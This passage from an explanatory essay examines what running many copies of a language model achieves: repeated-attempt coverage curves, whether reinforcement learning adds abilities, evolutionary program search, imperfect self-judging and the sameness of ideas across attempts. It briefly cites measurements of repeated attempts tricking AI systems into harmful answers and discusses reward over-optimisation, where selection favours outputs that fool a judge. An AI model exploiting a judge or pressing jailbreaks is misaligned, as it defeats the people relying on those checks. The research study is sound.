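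After ten attempts, the model has solved most of the first group and little else, and 65 per cent of the whole set remains unsolved. After 100 attempts, it has solved all of the first group and most of the second, and 33 per cent remains. After 1,000 attempts, 16.5 per cent remains. Each tenfold increase in attempts solves roughly one more group. Each group is half the size of the last, so the unsolved share halves each time, which is a power law with an exponent of about −0.3. At each of these points, more than 70 per cent of the unsolved problems are in groups where the model has solved less than a tenth of the problems.

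The same reasoning explains an exception in other researchers' measurements of how often repeated attempts could trick AI systems into answering harmful requests. For most systems, the average success rate followed a power law as attempts increased, but for Llama 3 8B Instruct it improved faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attackers had succeeded on every request to this model within the allowed number of attempts, so no requests were hard enough to slow the improvement in the average.

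If the invented set continues in the same way, a million attempts per problem leave 2.1 per cent of the problems unsolved. If the model cannot solve anything beyond the fourth group, a thousand attempts would leave 16.5 per cent unsolved and a million would leave 6.3 per cent. If the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving each problem beyond the fourth group on each attempt, a thousand attempts would leave 16.4 per cent unsolved and a million would leave almost none. Someone who had made 1,000 attempts per problem could hardly tell these three cases apart.

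Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that if an experiment makes n attempts per problem, the counts of successes determine average coverage for up to n attempts. For more than n attempts, the counts generally leave a range of possible values. Testing more problems doesn't remove that range, and only more attempts per problem or an assumption about the hard cases can narrow it.

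Using the records that Brown and colleagues had published, they measured the range of failure rates possible after 1,000 attempts per problem, given the results of only 16. In the best of four cases, the highest possible rate was 1.5 times the lowest, and in the worst it was over 2,600 times the lowest. Knowing the results of 64 attempts narrowed the range to about 3 per cent on MATH. Going from 10,000 attempts to a million is a hundredfold increase, larger than going from either 16 or 64 to 1,000.

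Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts at each, and the benefit of more attempts depends on whether it can solve them at all. If all 87 are impossible for it, coverage stays at 38 per cent however many copies run. If each attempt at them has a two-in-a-million chance of success, a million attempts per problem would raise coverage to about 92 per cent, and there was about an 18 per cent chance of seeing no success in the 870,000 attempts already made. Faulty tests probably account for some of the 87, since Brown and colleagues found that 35 of 122 CodeContests problems had tests that rejected a solution listed as correct. Gemma-2B's predicted 23 per cent also depends on a guess about problems it has never solved.

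Schaeffer and colleagues offer a better way to forecast coverage: first estimate how success probabilities are distributed across problems, then calculate coverage from that distribution. On artificial data, this method needed between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the attempts that ordinary curve-fitting needed, but it still assumes a shape for the distribution among the hardest problems. They also suspect that power laws are common partly because test designers choose problems with a wide spread of difficulty. Open research problems might have a different spread, in which case the curves from these tests would predict coverage on them poorly.

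### Does training add abilities or make them likelier?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method companies use to improve their models, also relies on many attempts and a checker. The model attempts each training problem several times, a checker marks the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make text like the successful attempts more likely. If this only makes the model more likely to do what it could already do, enough copies of the original (the base model) could match the trained model wherever a checker exists. If it adds new abilities, even many base copies would miss some of what one trained copy can do.

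Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared several base models with versions further trained by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and picture-based problems. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base versions overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

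Yue and colleagues think that training concentrates a model on approaches that already work and makes it less likely to use rarer ones that would have solved other problems. Two further results support this view. A trained model tended to write text that its base model was also quite likely to write. And when a model learned from a stronger model's written reasoning instead, its coverage rose at every number of attempts, which suggests that outside knowledge can widen what a model can do.

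The base models' lead might come from lucky guesses, because a model that varies more also guesses more. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand. Among GSM8K problems on which a model was right less than 5 per cent of the time, the base model had at least one sound solution on 24 out of 25 and the trained model on 23 out of 25. On a harder competition the counts were five out of six and four out of six, but these samples are too small to be conclusive. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) tested a 32-billion-weight model and counted an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that standard, the trained version stayed ahead at every number of attempts up to 1,024. So at least part of the base models' lead in mathematics may come from right answers with wrong reasoning. Luck is a weaker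 explanation in programming, where Yue and colleagues found the same pattern, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance.

Other results from 2025 are also mixed. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found that after training, more questions went from having verified successes to having none than the reverse. A survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), describes a project called ProRL in which much longer training kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult programming tasks, while the gains levelled off on others.

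The results from 2026 mostly explain when each side is right. For short training on easy mathematics, Yue and colleagues' account holds up well. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given up to 64 attempts. Longer training produced a modest but real gain in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reported a loss of breadth in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, whose coverage from 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent after training. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test had only 30 problems and the drop amounts to one of them.

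Results appear to differ on tasks with several dependent steps. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to answer questions by searching a set of documents. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the trained agent solved five that the base agent never solved, and missed one that the base agent solved. On questions that needed two unrelated searches, the counts were again five and one. Luck alone would produce a combined split at least as uneven as ten to two about 4 per cent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong. On mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, the trained agent gained three problems and lost three.

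Reinforcement learning also seems to need some existing ability to build on. In *Select and Improve* (2026), it taught a model to solve long chains of combined problems only if earlier training had included some short chains. A model that had learned each part separately but had not been trained on combinations did not improve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, and this happens with problems just beyond a model's reach. Help from a teacher during training is one way around this.

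In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained very small models from scratch on a text puzzle. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed, and after a few failures it is better to use a hammer. The researchers controlled how often the training games showed a player switching to the hammer in time. When the player switched in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, the model learned to switch in nine out of ten training runs with small groups of attempts. When the player switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, the model did not learn to switch in any of 90 runs.

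The researchers then gave the 1-in-232 models four to eight times as much training, and 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. Whether a run learned depended on how many groups of attempts contained at least one success with the new tool. With about 35 such groups, a run had an even chance of learning. The models that learned had picked up a general habit of trying the other tool after failures. One did so even on an obstacle where no training attempt had used the other tool. These are toy models, and the figure of 35 depends on the training recipe, but the mechanism probably applies to larger models.

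Much of the dispute depends on how many attempts count as a fair test. If training raises the chance of success from one in a million to one in ten, it seems to create a new ability when the base model gets 256 attempts, but only to save effort when it gets ten million. In practice, the trained model needs about ten attempts per success instead of about a million. Training also lets many copies produce better work in a way that sampling alone can't. Once a few copies have found a rare success, training can make it common in every later copy, and the next round of attempts starts from a better model.

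### Building on earlier attempts

Evolutionary program search lets later attempts build on earlier ones without changing the model's weights. The best-known examples are Google DeepMind's FunSearch (January 2024) and AlphaEvolve (June 2025). A user asks the model for a program that produces an answer to a mathematical problem, rather than for the answer itself, because a computer can run the program and score its output.

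The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator that gives each program a score. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the AlphaEvolve loop, the system takes some of the better programs found so far and asks a language model to change them. The evaluator scores the new versions. The best of those that run correctly go into a database, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), and the next round draws on them. Many attempts can run at once. (AlphaEvolve uses more than one language model, so its attempts do not all come from copies in the strict sense.)

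A system that always built on the single best program would soon be making only small changes to one idea. AlphaEvolve can avoid this herding by keeping several populations of programs that develop separately, or by keeping the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

The loop works best when the evaluator can score partial progress. If the task is to pack shapes into a box, a slightly tighter packing gets a slightly higher score, and the next attempt can start from there. A proof checker that only accepts or rejects finished proofs gives no indication of which failed attempts came closer.

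*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* presents new mathematical constructions that AlphaEvolve found, and cites work by another group that used AlphaEvolve to prove new limits on approximation. Such a limit means that, under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a certain distance of the best one. The problems for which the group proved limits included a version of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of places) and MAX-k-CUT (dividing a network into k parts so that as many links as possible run between them).

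It is hard to know how much the number of attempts contributed to such results. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, found that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would guide it to valid solutions. Such results do not seem to require access to one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, though the paper did not compare the two on equal budgets.

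## Tests of whether a model can pick its own best work

Systems like AlphaEvolve depend on a program that scores every attempt. Nobody knows how to write such a program for business plans, research proposals, or most other creative and scientific work. Without one, generating a million ideas helps only to the extent that the model's own ranking, or some other selection method, can pick out the good ones.

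### Four ways to choose

Majority voting only works when answers can match exactly, as numbers or multiple-choice letters do. It couldn't pick the best of a million short stories, because each would be different and get one vote. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, also note that voting can lower accuracy on hard tasks, as the jury theorem predicts when each voter is usually wrong.

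A reward model is a model that gives each output a number. To train one, people choose the better of two outputs many times over, and the training program adjusts the scores until they predict those choices. A common formula is

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(s_B − s_A))

where s_A and s_B are the scores of the two outputs. A reward model often starts as a copy of the model that writes the outputs, but the extra training changes its weights, so this isn't quite self-ranking. When Brown and colleagues made 10,000 attempts at each mathematics problem, coverage kept rising, but majority voting and reward models stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

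In pairwise judging, a copy reads two outputs and picks the better one. Their order can affect the verdict, so careful users ask twice, reversing the order the second time. A million ideas form about 500 billion pairs, far too many to compare, but a tournament can produce a ranking from a small share of them.

Many such tournaments use Elo ratings, which come from chess. If idea A has rating R_A and idea B has rating R_B, the expected result for A is

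1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. With K at 32, if two ideas rated 1,200 meet, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. An idea rated 1,400 gains only 8 points for beating one rated 1,200, and drops 24 if it loses. If each of a million ideas plays 20 matches, the tournament needs ten million comparisons.

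Each idea in a tournament is in several matches, so the judge's random errors average out. A tournament does not correct an error that recurs in every match, such as a preference for confident prose.

### What imperfect judging costs

Suppose that the judge's scores and the true quality of the outputs follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. At r = 1 the judge ranks perfectly, and at r = 0 it is guessing. The true quality of output i then has a part that the judge's score reflects and a part that it misses:

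quality of output i = μ + σ × (r × j_i + √(1 − r²) × e_i)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of true quality, j_i is the judge's score in standard deviations from its own mean, and e_i is an independent standard normal draw. Choosing the output with the highest score means choosing the largest j_i, which for N independent outputs has the expected value a_N, the same expected maximum as before. The choice has no connection with e_i, which therefore averages zero. The expected quality of the chosen output is

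μ + r × σ × a_N

Compared with a perfect checker, the judge keeps a share r of the gain, whatever the number of copies.

Tests of judging usually report pairwise accuracy, meaning how often the judge picks the better of two outputs. For a random pair, the difference in judged score and the difference in true quality also have correlation r, and the judge is right when the two differences have the same sign. For normal variables the chance of that is

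pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

so r = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)). The table gives the expected gain over a single attempt, in standard deviations of true quality.

| Pairwise accuracy | r | Best of 10 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 77% | 0.75 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 |
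| 100% | 1.00 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |

A judge with 60 per cent accuracy choosing from a million outputs does about as well as a perfect judge choosing from ten. On the test with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a perfect judge's choice from a million outputs averages 99, while the 60 per cent judge's averages 65. A judge with 77 per cent accuracy choosing from a million does about as well as a perfect judge choosing from about 4,500. Improving the judge can therefore help far more than adding copies. A 77 per cent judge choosing from ten outputs does about as well as a 60 per cent judge choosing from 6,000.

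These figures assume that the judge makes the same errors each time it rates the same output. If the errors were random and independent, averaging ten verdicts on each output would raise r from 0.31 to 0.72. Copies of one model seem unlikely to gain that much, since Li and Hai found that repeated votes from the same model were almost perfectly correlated. The figures also assume normal distributions, and that the judge is as reliable about exceptional work as about ordinary work. It might recognize exceptional ideas more reliably than the formula implies, or it might mistake them for errors.

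### When more attempts make the choice worse

Stroebl and colleagues studied judges that can wrongly accept an answer. They had models write short programs and used each problem's ordinary unit tests as the judge. Unit tests are small programs that check whether code gives the right results. The researchers then ran a much larger set of hidden tests to find out which accepted programs worked. One accepted program was supposed to pick the positive numbers from a list, but it also rounded decimals to whole numbers. The ordinary tests missed this error because they contained only whole numbers.

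Errors like this put a ceiling on what repeated attempts can achieve. Let p be the chance that an attempt at a problem is correct, and f the chance that it is wrong but passes the tests. If a user keeps the first program that passes, and every correct program passes, the chance that it works is

p / (p + f)

With p at 2 per cent and f at 1 per cent, this is 67 per cent. A million copies make it almost certain that some program will pass, but the chance that the accepted program works stays at 67 per cent.

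Weaker models had a lower maximum performance, and Stroebl and colleagues estimated that even with unlimited attempts, several of them would not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model of the time. They also found that when the harm from accepting a faulty program was four times the benefit of a working one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even if attempts were free. Most easy problems yield a working program within a few attempts, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

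The size of the effect varied, and for some models the best number of attempts was much higher when mistakes did little harm. The tests also used simple problems and models from 2024. But the ceiling applies to any judge that accepts some wrong answers. This explains why proof checkers, which accept none, have been so useful for large numbers of attempts.

When a judge gives scores, picking the highest score also favours outputs that the judge overrates. In the normal model this only slows the improvement from adding copies, but if a few outputs fool the judge completely, adding copies can make the result worse. Suppose one output in 100,000 is of average quality but so polished that a 77 per cent judge scores it above everything else. With 1,000 copies this hardly matters, and the expected gain is 2.4 standard deviations. The gain peaks at about 2.6 with between 5,000 and 10,000 copies,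 then falls to 1.2 with 100,000. With a million copies there are about ten such outputs, the judge almost always picks one of them, and the gain is close to zero.

Selecting outputs too intensely by a reward model's score can make them worse, which researchers call reward over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its scores. When they used the smaller models to select outputs, the large model's scores typically rose at first and then fell as the selection became more intense. Nobody has measured how often current models give high scores to bad research ideas, so it is hard to say whether selecting from the work of a million copies would go past the point where quality starts to fall.

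### Judging research proposals

The accuracies of 60 and 77 per cent come from a test of research judgement in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They scored alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

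Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher, after discussion, had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. Researchers who had not taken part in the discussion agreed with the preference an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and the weakest about 41 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance, so general progress in AI has evidently not brought steady progress on this test.

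With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way. Fable 5's r could therefore be anywhere from zero to 0.59, and its gain from a million ideas could be anywhere from zero to 2.9 standard deviations.

The pairs were also not random, and a two-point gap makes a pair easier to judge, so accuracy on random pairs is probably lower. Baig and colleagues found that, for proposals that answered different questions, researchers agreed on 79 per cent of pairs with a gap of at least two points, but on only 64 per cent when the gap could be as small as one point. An accuracy of 64 per cent gives an r of 0.43 and a gain of 2.1 standard deviations from a million ideas, well below the 3.6 in the table.

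Two other features of the test make judges look worse than they are. First, agreement between two fallible experts understates how well each tracks true quality. If their errors are independent and their scores correlate at 0.43, each expert's scores correlate with true quality at √0.43, or 0.65, which brings the gain back up to 3.2. Second, Opus 4.6 had already graded and filtered the proposals before anyone else read them. Some of the remaining differences were therefore ones that a model had failed to notice, and a model might do better on unfiltered proposals.

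The most worrying result for a user choosing between copies is that Fable 5 appears to do much worse when both proposals answer the same question. It scored 69 per cent on the 74 pairs that came from different questions. If its overall score of 60 per cent comes from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs that came from the same question. Choosing among a million attempts at one task always means comparing answers to the same question.

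Both the researchers and the models had instructions not to dwell on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often ignored them. This concern seemed to drive 42 per cent of the models' judgements on pairs from the same question, compared with 5 per cent on other pairs. Part of the problem may be easy to fix, since removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points.

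In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected to the comparison with humans because the humans could revise their scores after talking to a colleague and the models could not. Before these conversations, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time. One of the paper's authors accepted that it would be more precise to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but doubted that a staged discussion would help a model more than extra time to reason. Of the models tested at different settings, only Fable 5 improved consistently with more reasoning, from 48 per cent at low effort to 60 per cent at the highest setting. Another reader estimated that the humans had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and suggested that neither side had the time or tools to form a considered opinion.

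*TastyBench* tested the same question by having models read summaries of two papers and predict which would collect citations faster. The models did badly, but the post cautions that citation speed may be a poor measure of research quality, so the result adds little to the case against models as judges.

### Google's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist is the most thorough published attempt to get copies of a model to rank and improve their own ideas. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues built it from copies of Gemini 2.0 with different instructions and described it in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025). *Nature* published the study in May 2026.

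A scientist describes a research goal in ordinary language. Generation agents search the literature, simulate debates between experts and write hypotheses. Reflection agents review each hypothesis, first quickly without a web search, then with one. For a deeper review, they break the hypothesis into its assumptions and check each one separately.

Surviving hypotheses enter an Elo tournament with a rating of 1,200. A ranking agent writes out a debate of several turns before choosing a winner between highly rated hypotheses, but makes only a single quick comparison between lower-rated ones. The system tends to match similar hypotheses, and gives priority to new entries and top-ranked ones.

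Evolution agents then write new hypotheses based on the leaders. They may combine two of them, simplify one, fill a gap in its reasoning or deliberately try something different. The originals stay in the tournament, so a bad revision can't displace a good idea without beating it. Another agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts. For example, if agents reviewing drugs for a brain disease usually question whether the drug can get from the blood into the brain, they will check this in every later review.

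Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones, and the ratings showed no sign of levelling off. The system therefore got better at writing hypotheses that its own judge rated highly. But the agents write new hypotheses in response to the judge's criticisms, which can lead to over-optimisation, so the ratings need to be compared with something outside the system.

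Gottweis and colleagues first checked the tournament's ratings against the correct answers to GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right on 78.4 per cent of the questions. This is good evidence that the tournament can pick out correct answers when a question has a settled one.

The evidence on open-ended ideas is much weaker. The researchers took 200 recent biology papers, had the system propose hypotheses without access to the findings, and tested whether it gave correct hypotheses higher review scores than incorrect ones. A correct hypothesis outscored an incorrect one 52.1 per cent of the time with ordinary reviews, and 59.7 per cent with the summary of recurring criticisms. The correlation between review scores and the quality of the ideas rose from 0.10 to 0.23. At a correlation of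 0.23, the highest-scored of a million ideas would be about 1.1 standard deviations better than the average one. The system may judge ideas better through the tournament's debates than through reviews, but Gottweis and colleagues give no equivalent figure for the tournament's ratings of these ideas.

Human experts also compared Co-Scientist with three ordinary models on 11 biomedical goals, without knowing which system produced each output. They gave Co-Scientist the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale where 1 is best and 4 is worst. Random ranking would average 2.5, and with only 11 goals the difference could easily be luck. The experts also gave Co-Scientist the highest marks for novelty and impact, 3.64 and 3.09 out of 5.

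Some of the system's suggestions succeeded in laboratory tests. For acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, oncologists chose five existing drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked suggestions, and three of them inhibited cancer cells in a dish. Some of these drugs already had evidence supporting their use against the cancer. The researchers then asked for drugs that nobody had tried against it, and experts picked three for testing. One of them, KIRA6, worked in one line of leukaemia cells at an eighteenth of the dose needed in non-cancerous control cells, but two other leukaemia lines were less sensitive to it than the control cells were. The researchers also tested seven drug combinations. The drugs in five of them worked better together than separately in one cell line, and those in three did so in another.

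In one study, drugs aimed at two of three proposed targets reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue without poisoning the cells. These early results are far from showing that a drug helps patients.

These results are also only indirect evidence about ranking. The laboratories tested highly ranked ideas that experts had then picked, and did not test a sample of low-ranked ideas for comparison. Three successes in five might reflect the ranking, the experts' choices or the fact that many cancer drugs kill cancer cells in a dish. Stronger evidence for the ranking comes from microbiology. A team had discovered, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA that can carry antibiotic resistance spread between species of bacteria. Given only brief background, Co-Scientist proposed the same mechanism within two days and ranked it first. But this was only one problem, chosen by scientists who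 knew it had an answer.

Nature Asia reported that the system's developers at Google want a scientist to stay involved throughout. For the leukaemia work, an expert spent less than an hour writing the request and about three hours reviewing the results.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Optimists have a good reason to expect self-ranking to work, because judging work can be easier than producing it. Checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one, and a reader can recognise a good joke without being able to write it. The judge can examine the finished work, compare it with alternatives and use tools. Co-Scientist's reviewers gave ideas from published papers an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without a web search. With a search, the average fell to 2.38, which was much closer to the truth.

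The advantage shrinks when quality depends on facts that nobody has yet. A reader can check the logic of a research proposal but can't know whether the method will work until someone runs the experiment. Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions and attributed 23 per cent of disagreements to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, 21 per cent to different weightings of importance, novelty and practicality, and 17 per cent to misreading. A careful model should be able to avoid the misreadings.

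Another problem with having copies judge their own model's work is that a false belief, about chemistry for example, can affect both the proposal and the verdict on it. Using a different model as the judge may help, although different models also share many errors.

Producing research has become cheap and fast. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, describe one system that writes a full paper for about $15 and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours. They conclude that AI can produce plausible research faster than it can verify that the research is correct. Some ideas look promising until someone tries them, and some code runs without errors but implements the wrong method.

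A weak judge can still be very useful for drawing up a shortlist. If a 60 per cent judge picks the 1,000 most promising of a million ideas and experiments then reveal the true quality of each, the best of them averages 4.1 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 1,000 ideas chosen at random averages 3.2, and the best of the whole million 4.9. If there is no money for experiments, the judge can pass its top 30 to a human expert who is 77 per cent accurate, much as Co-Scientist passed 30 drugs to oncologists. The expert's choice then averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.5 for the judge alone or for the expert choosing from 30 random ideas. The combination works this well only if the expert and the model make different mistakes.

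## Studies of how much the ideas of copies differ

Even a perfect judge can only choose from what the copies write. If a million copies write variations on 200 ideas, the user has only 200 ideas to choose from. Since 2024, several groups have measured how soon models start to repeat themselves, mostly on tasks such as research proposals, stories and slogans, where many different answers could be good.

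### How to measure variety

Most of these studies rely on embeddings. An embedding is a list of several hundred or more numbers that a separate model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for lists that point the same way and about 0 for unrelated ones. This method takes little enough computation to use on millions of texts, but it picks up topic, format and style as well as ideas. Two slogans for the same shoe will score as similar whatever they claim about it. Two hypotheses can also score as similar when they contradict each other, for example when one predicts that a drug raises blood pressure and the other that it lowers it.

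Researchers can turn these similarities into a number of ideas by counting duplicates. They pick a threshold, such as 0.8, and count a text as new only if its similarity to every earlier text is below that threshold. The count is easy to understand but depends on the threshold. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a test that sorted pieces of prompts into kinds, once coarsely and once finely. Whether new kinds ran out depended on how fine the sorting was, not on the task.

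The Vendi score estimates how many really different answers a set contains, without a threshold. It starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs of answers. The eigenvalues of that table measure, roughly, how much of the set lies in each independent direction. After dividing them by their sum to get shares λ_i, the score is

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

Sixteen identical answers have a Vendi score of 1, and sixteen unrelated ones have a score of 16. If every pair has a similarity of 0.5, the score is 7.1, and at 0.8 it falls to 2.7. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, asked five experts which of two sets of proposals was more varied, and the Vendi score matched their choice 87 per cent of the time. But nonsense answers would also score well, because they would have little in common. The score also can't exceed the number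 of dimensions in the embeddings, which is 768 for one common embedding model, so it is a poor way to count the ideas of a million copies.

Counting different words is a worse way to measure how much ideas differ than any of these. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) describes long conversations between models in which new words kept appearing while the meaning narrowed. After 500 rounds, the conversations contained 3,572 different words on average, slightly more than the 3,382 expected from drawing words at random with the same frequencies.

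### Two hundred ideas from 4,000 attempts

In the best-known count of research ideas, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics in language-model research, such as reducing bias. To avoid repetition, they included in each prompt ten papers picked at random from a relevant set, the titles of all earlier ideas, and a request not to repeat them. Even so, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on a topic had a similarity score below 0.8 with every earlier idea. The share of new ideas fell from batch to batch, and the total number of new ideas levelled off.

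Two simple curves that pass through the measured point can be extended to a million attempts. The first is for a fixed pool of 200 equally likely ideas. In the second, the number of distinct ideas grows as k^0.64, where k is the number of attempts.

| Attempts | Closed pool of 200 | Growth as a power |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 199 | 82 |
| 3,000 | 200 | 166 |
| 4,000 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000,000 | 200 | 6,800 |

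The closed pool fits better, because the measured total levelled off. Under the power law, about one attempt in 30 would still have been producing a new idea at the end. But the ideas can't all have been equally likely, and 4,000 attempts give little information about the rare ones. An idea that comes up once in 100,000 attempts has a 4 per cent chance of appearing in 4,000, and is almost certain to appear in a million. A million attempts would therefore probably produce more than 200 different ideas, though I would be surprised by anything near 6,800 from the same prompt.

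Biologists meet the same problem when they estimate how many species they have not yet seen, and their methods use the rare finds. The chance that the next find is a new species is roughly f_1/n, where n is the number of finds so far and f_1 is the number of species seen exactly once. If f_2 is the number seen exactly twice, a standard estimate of the unseen species is

unseen ≥ f_1² / (2 × f_2)

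*The Statistical Compass* (2026) gives the example of Shakespeare, whose known works contain 31,534 different words, 14,376 of them used once and 4,343 twice. The formula suggests that he knew at least 23,800 more. Applying it to a model's independent attempts would narrow the range of 200 to 6,800 and would cost far less than running a million attempts.

The difference affects how good the best idea is. Suppose each distinct idea's quality is independent of the others and repeats add nothing. On the test with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, a perfect judge's choice would score an average of 77 with 200 distinct ideas, 88 with 6,800, and 99 if all million ideas were different.

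Running a million attempts at one prompt is also the least promising way to spend the money. Splitting the attempts among 250 narrower topics, 4,000 to each, would produce up to 50,000 distinct ideas if each topic had its own pool of 200, though overlap between the pools would lower the total.

### Repetition within and between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested whether the problem extends beyond research ideas. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots and collected 50 responses to each from every model, with 25 models in the main results. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a social media page about success, two of Alibaba's Qwen models both wrote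 "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two good, different answers to the same request would be. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues caution that this is only a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. Among pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same request.

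The two groups also disagree about the study's best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues saw two main clusters in the responses, time as a river and time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test with 15 newer models and had another model label what each of 750 responses compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them, but they compared time to 37 different things in all, including a pickpocket and a glacier. Responses about time were also among the least varied across the 12 subjects they tried.

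Running more copies will turn up more rare comparisons, but most of the rare ones came from asking, or allowing, one copy to give more than one answer. Of the 37 comparisons, 26 appeared only in responses that contained several metaphors. Among the 617 responses that contained a single metaphor, the effective number of comparisons (the Vendi formula applied to their shares) was just 1.86.

Neither group had people answer the same requests. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) includes that comparison for some creative tasks. When the task was to think of unusual uses for everyday objects, the gap was fairly small: GPT-5.4 scored 0.87 on a scale where 1 means as varied as people. Models also reused the sentence patterns of advertising slogans more than people did.

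### Stories and poems

In fiction and poetry, sameness is hard to notice in a single piece. A reader may like one story and find only after reading fifty that they share a plot. The writer Gwern, in *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*, blames this sameness on how companies tune their models. They collect ratings of single outputs from many people and train the model towards whatever is most popular. Ordinary raters tend to prefer the tuned models' poems, so nothing in the process penalises a model for writing rhyming quatrains every time.

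On this view, the problem is companies' lack of interest rather than a basic limit of language models. Gwern's example is the music service Suno, whose lyrics became less monotonous after the company switched to a model tuned for lyrics, but this is one person's judgement of one product. The essay's proposed tests would be more informative. In one, a model expands a summary into a story, summarises the story and expands the new summary, until it writes the same story twice in a row. A model with little variety should start repeating itself early.

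Sameness may matter less to a user who wants one good story than to a publisher who wants a thousand, but it still limits what that user gains from running many copies. If every copy uses the same plot, the best of a million stories will be the best telling of that plot.

### One copy with a list, or many copies without one

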